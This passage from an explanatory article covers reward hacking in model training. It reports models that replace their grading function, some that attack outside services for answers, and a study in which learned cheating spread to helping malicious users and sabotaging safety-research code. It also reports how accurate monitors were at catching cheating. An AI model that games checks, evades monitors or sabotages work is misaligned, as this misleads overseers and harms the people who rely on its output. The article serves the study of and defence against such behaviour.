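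By the end of training, the model got credit for wrong programs on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. The same model trained without the loophole almost never cheated, so training with the loophole had taught it to cheat.

A model that replaces its grading function resembles a spammer who hijacks a mail account. In both cases the evidence would be hard to fake, so the attacker takes over whatever produces it. A mail operator can't secure everybody else's accounts, but a developer controls the whole training setup and can run the tests where the model's code can't reach them. That blocks the kinds of tampering the developer knows about. It wouldn't have been enough for the OpenAI models that attacked outside services in search of answers, because a stolen answer passes even when the tests haven't been tampered with.

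The researchers also tried leaving the loophole open and using a monitor to catch cheating. A perfect monitor that penalized every case kept cheating at about zero. When the monitor instead discarded cheating answers from training, cheating still rose slightly, to 0.9%. Correct programs that also replaced the function still earned rewards, so the model kept replacing it.

Imperfect monitors gave uneven results. Cheating averaged 15% when the penalties came from a monitor that was right 90% of the time. Another monitor, which looked for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet cheating stayed at zero. The kind of mistakes a monitor makes may therefore matter more than the number. A language model used as a monitor correctly identified 67% of cases before training but only about half during it, so a judge added to protect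 a check can lose accuracy just as a reward model does.

Learning to game a check can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments, which they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming rewards, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

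Because the researchers supplied the information and chose vulnerable environments, the study doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training. Still, it gives developers a reason to worry about more than the faulty programs that pass cheated tests, because training that rewards cheating can change the model's behavior in general. This differs from spam, where learning to get past a filter doesn't make the spammer more dishonest.

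Anthropic found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. A related method, tested on Qwen3-4B, aimed to reduce the cheating itself by encouraging it during training and removing the instruction afterward. This gave only modest protection, and the results varied a good deal from run to run.
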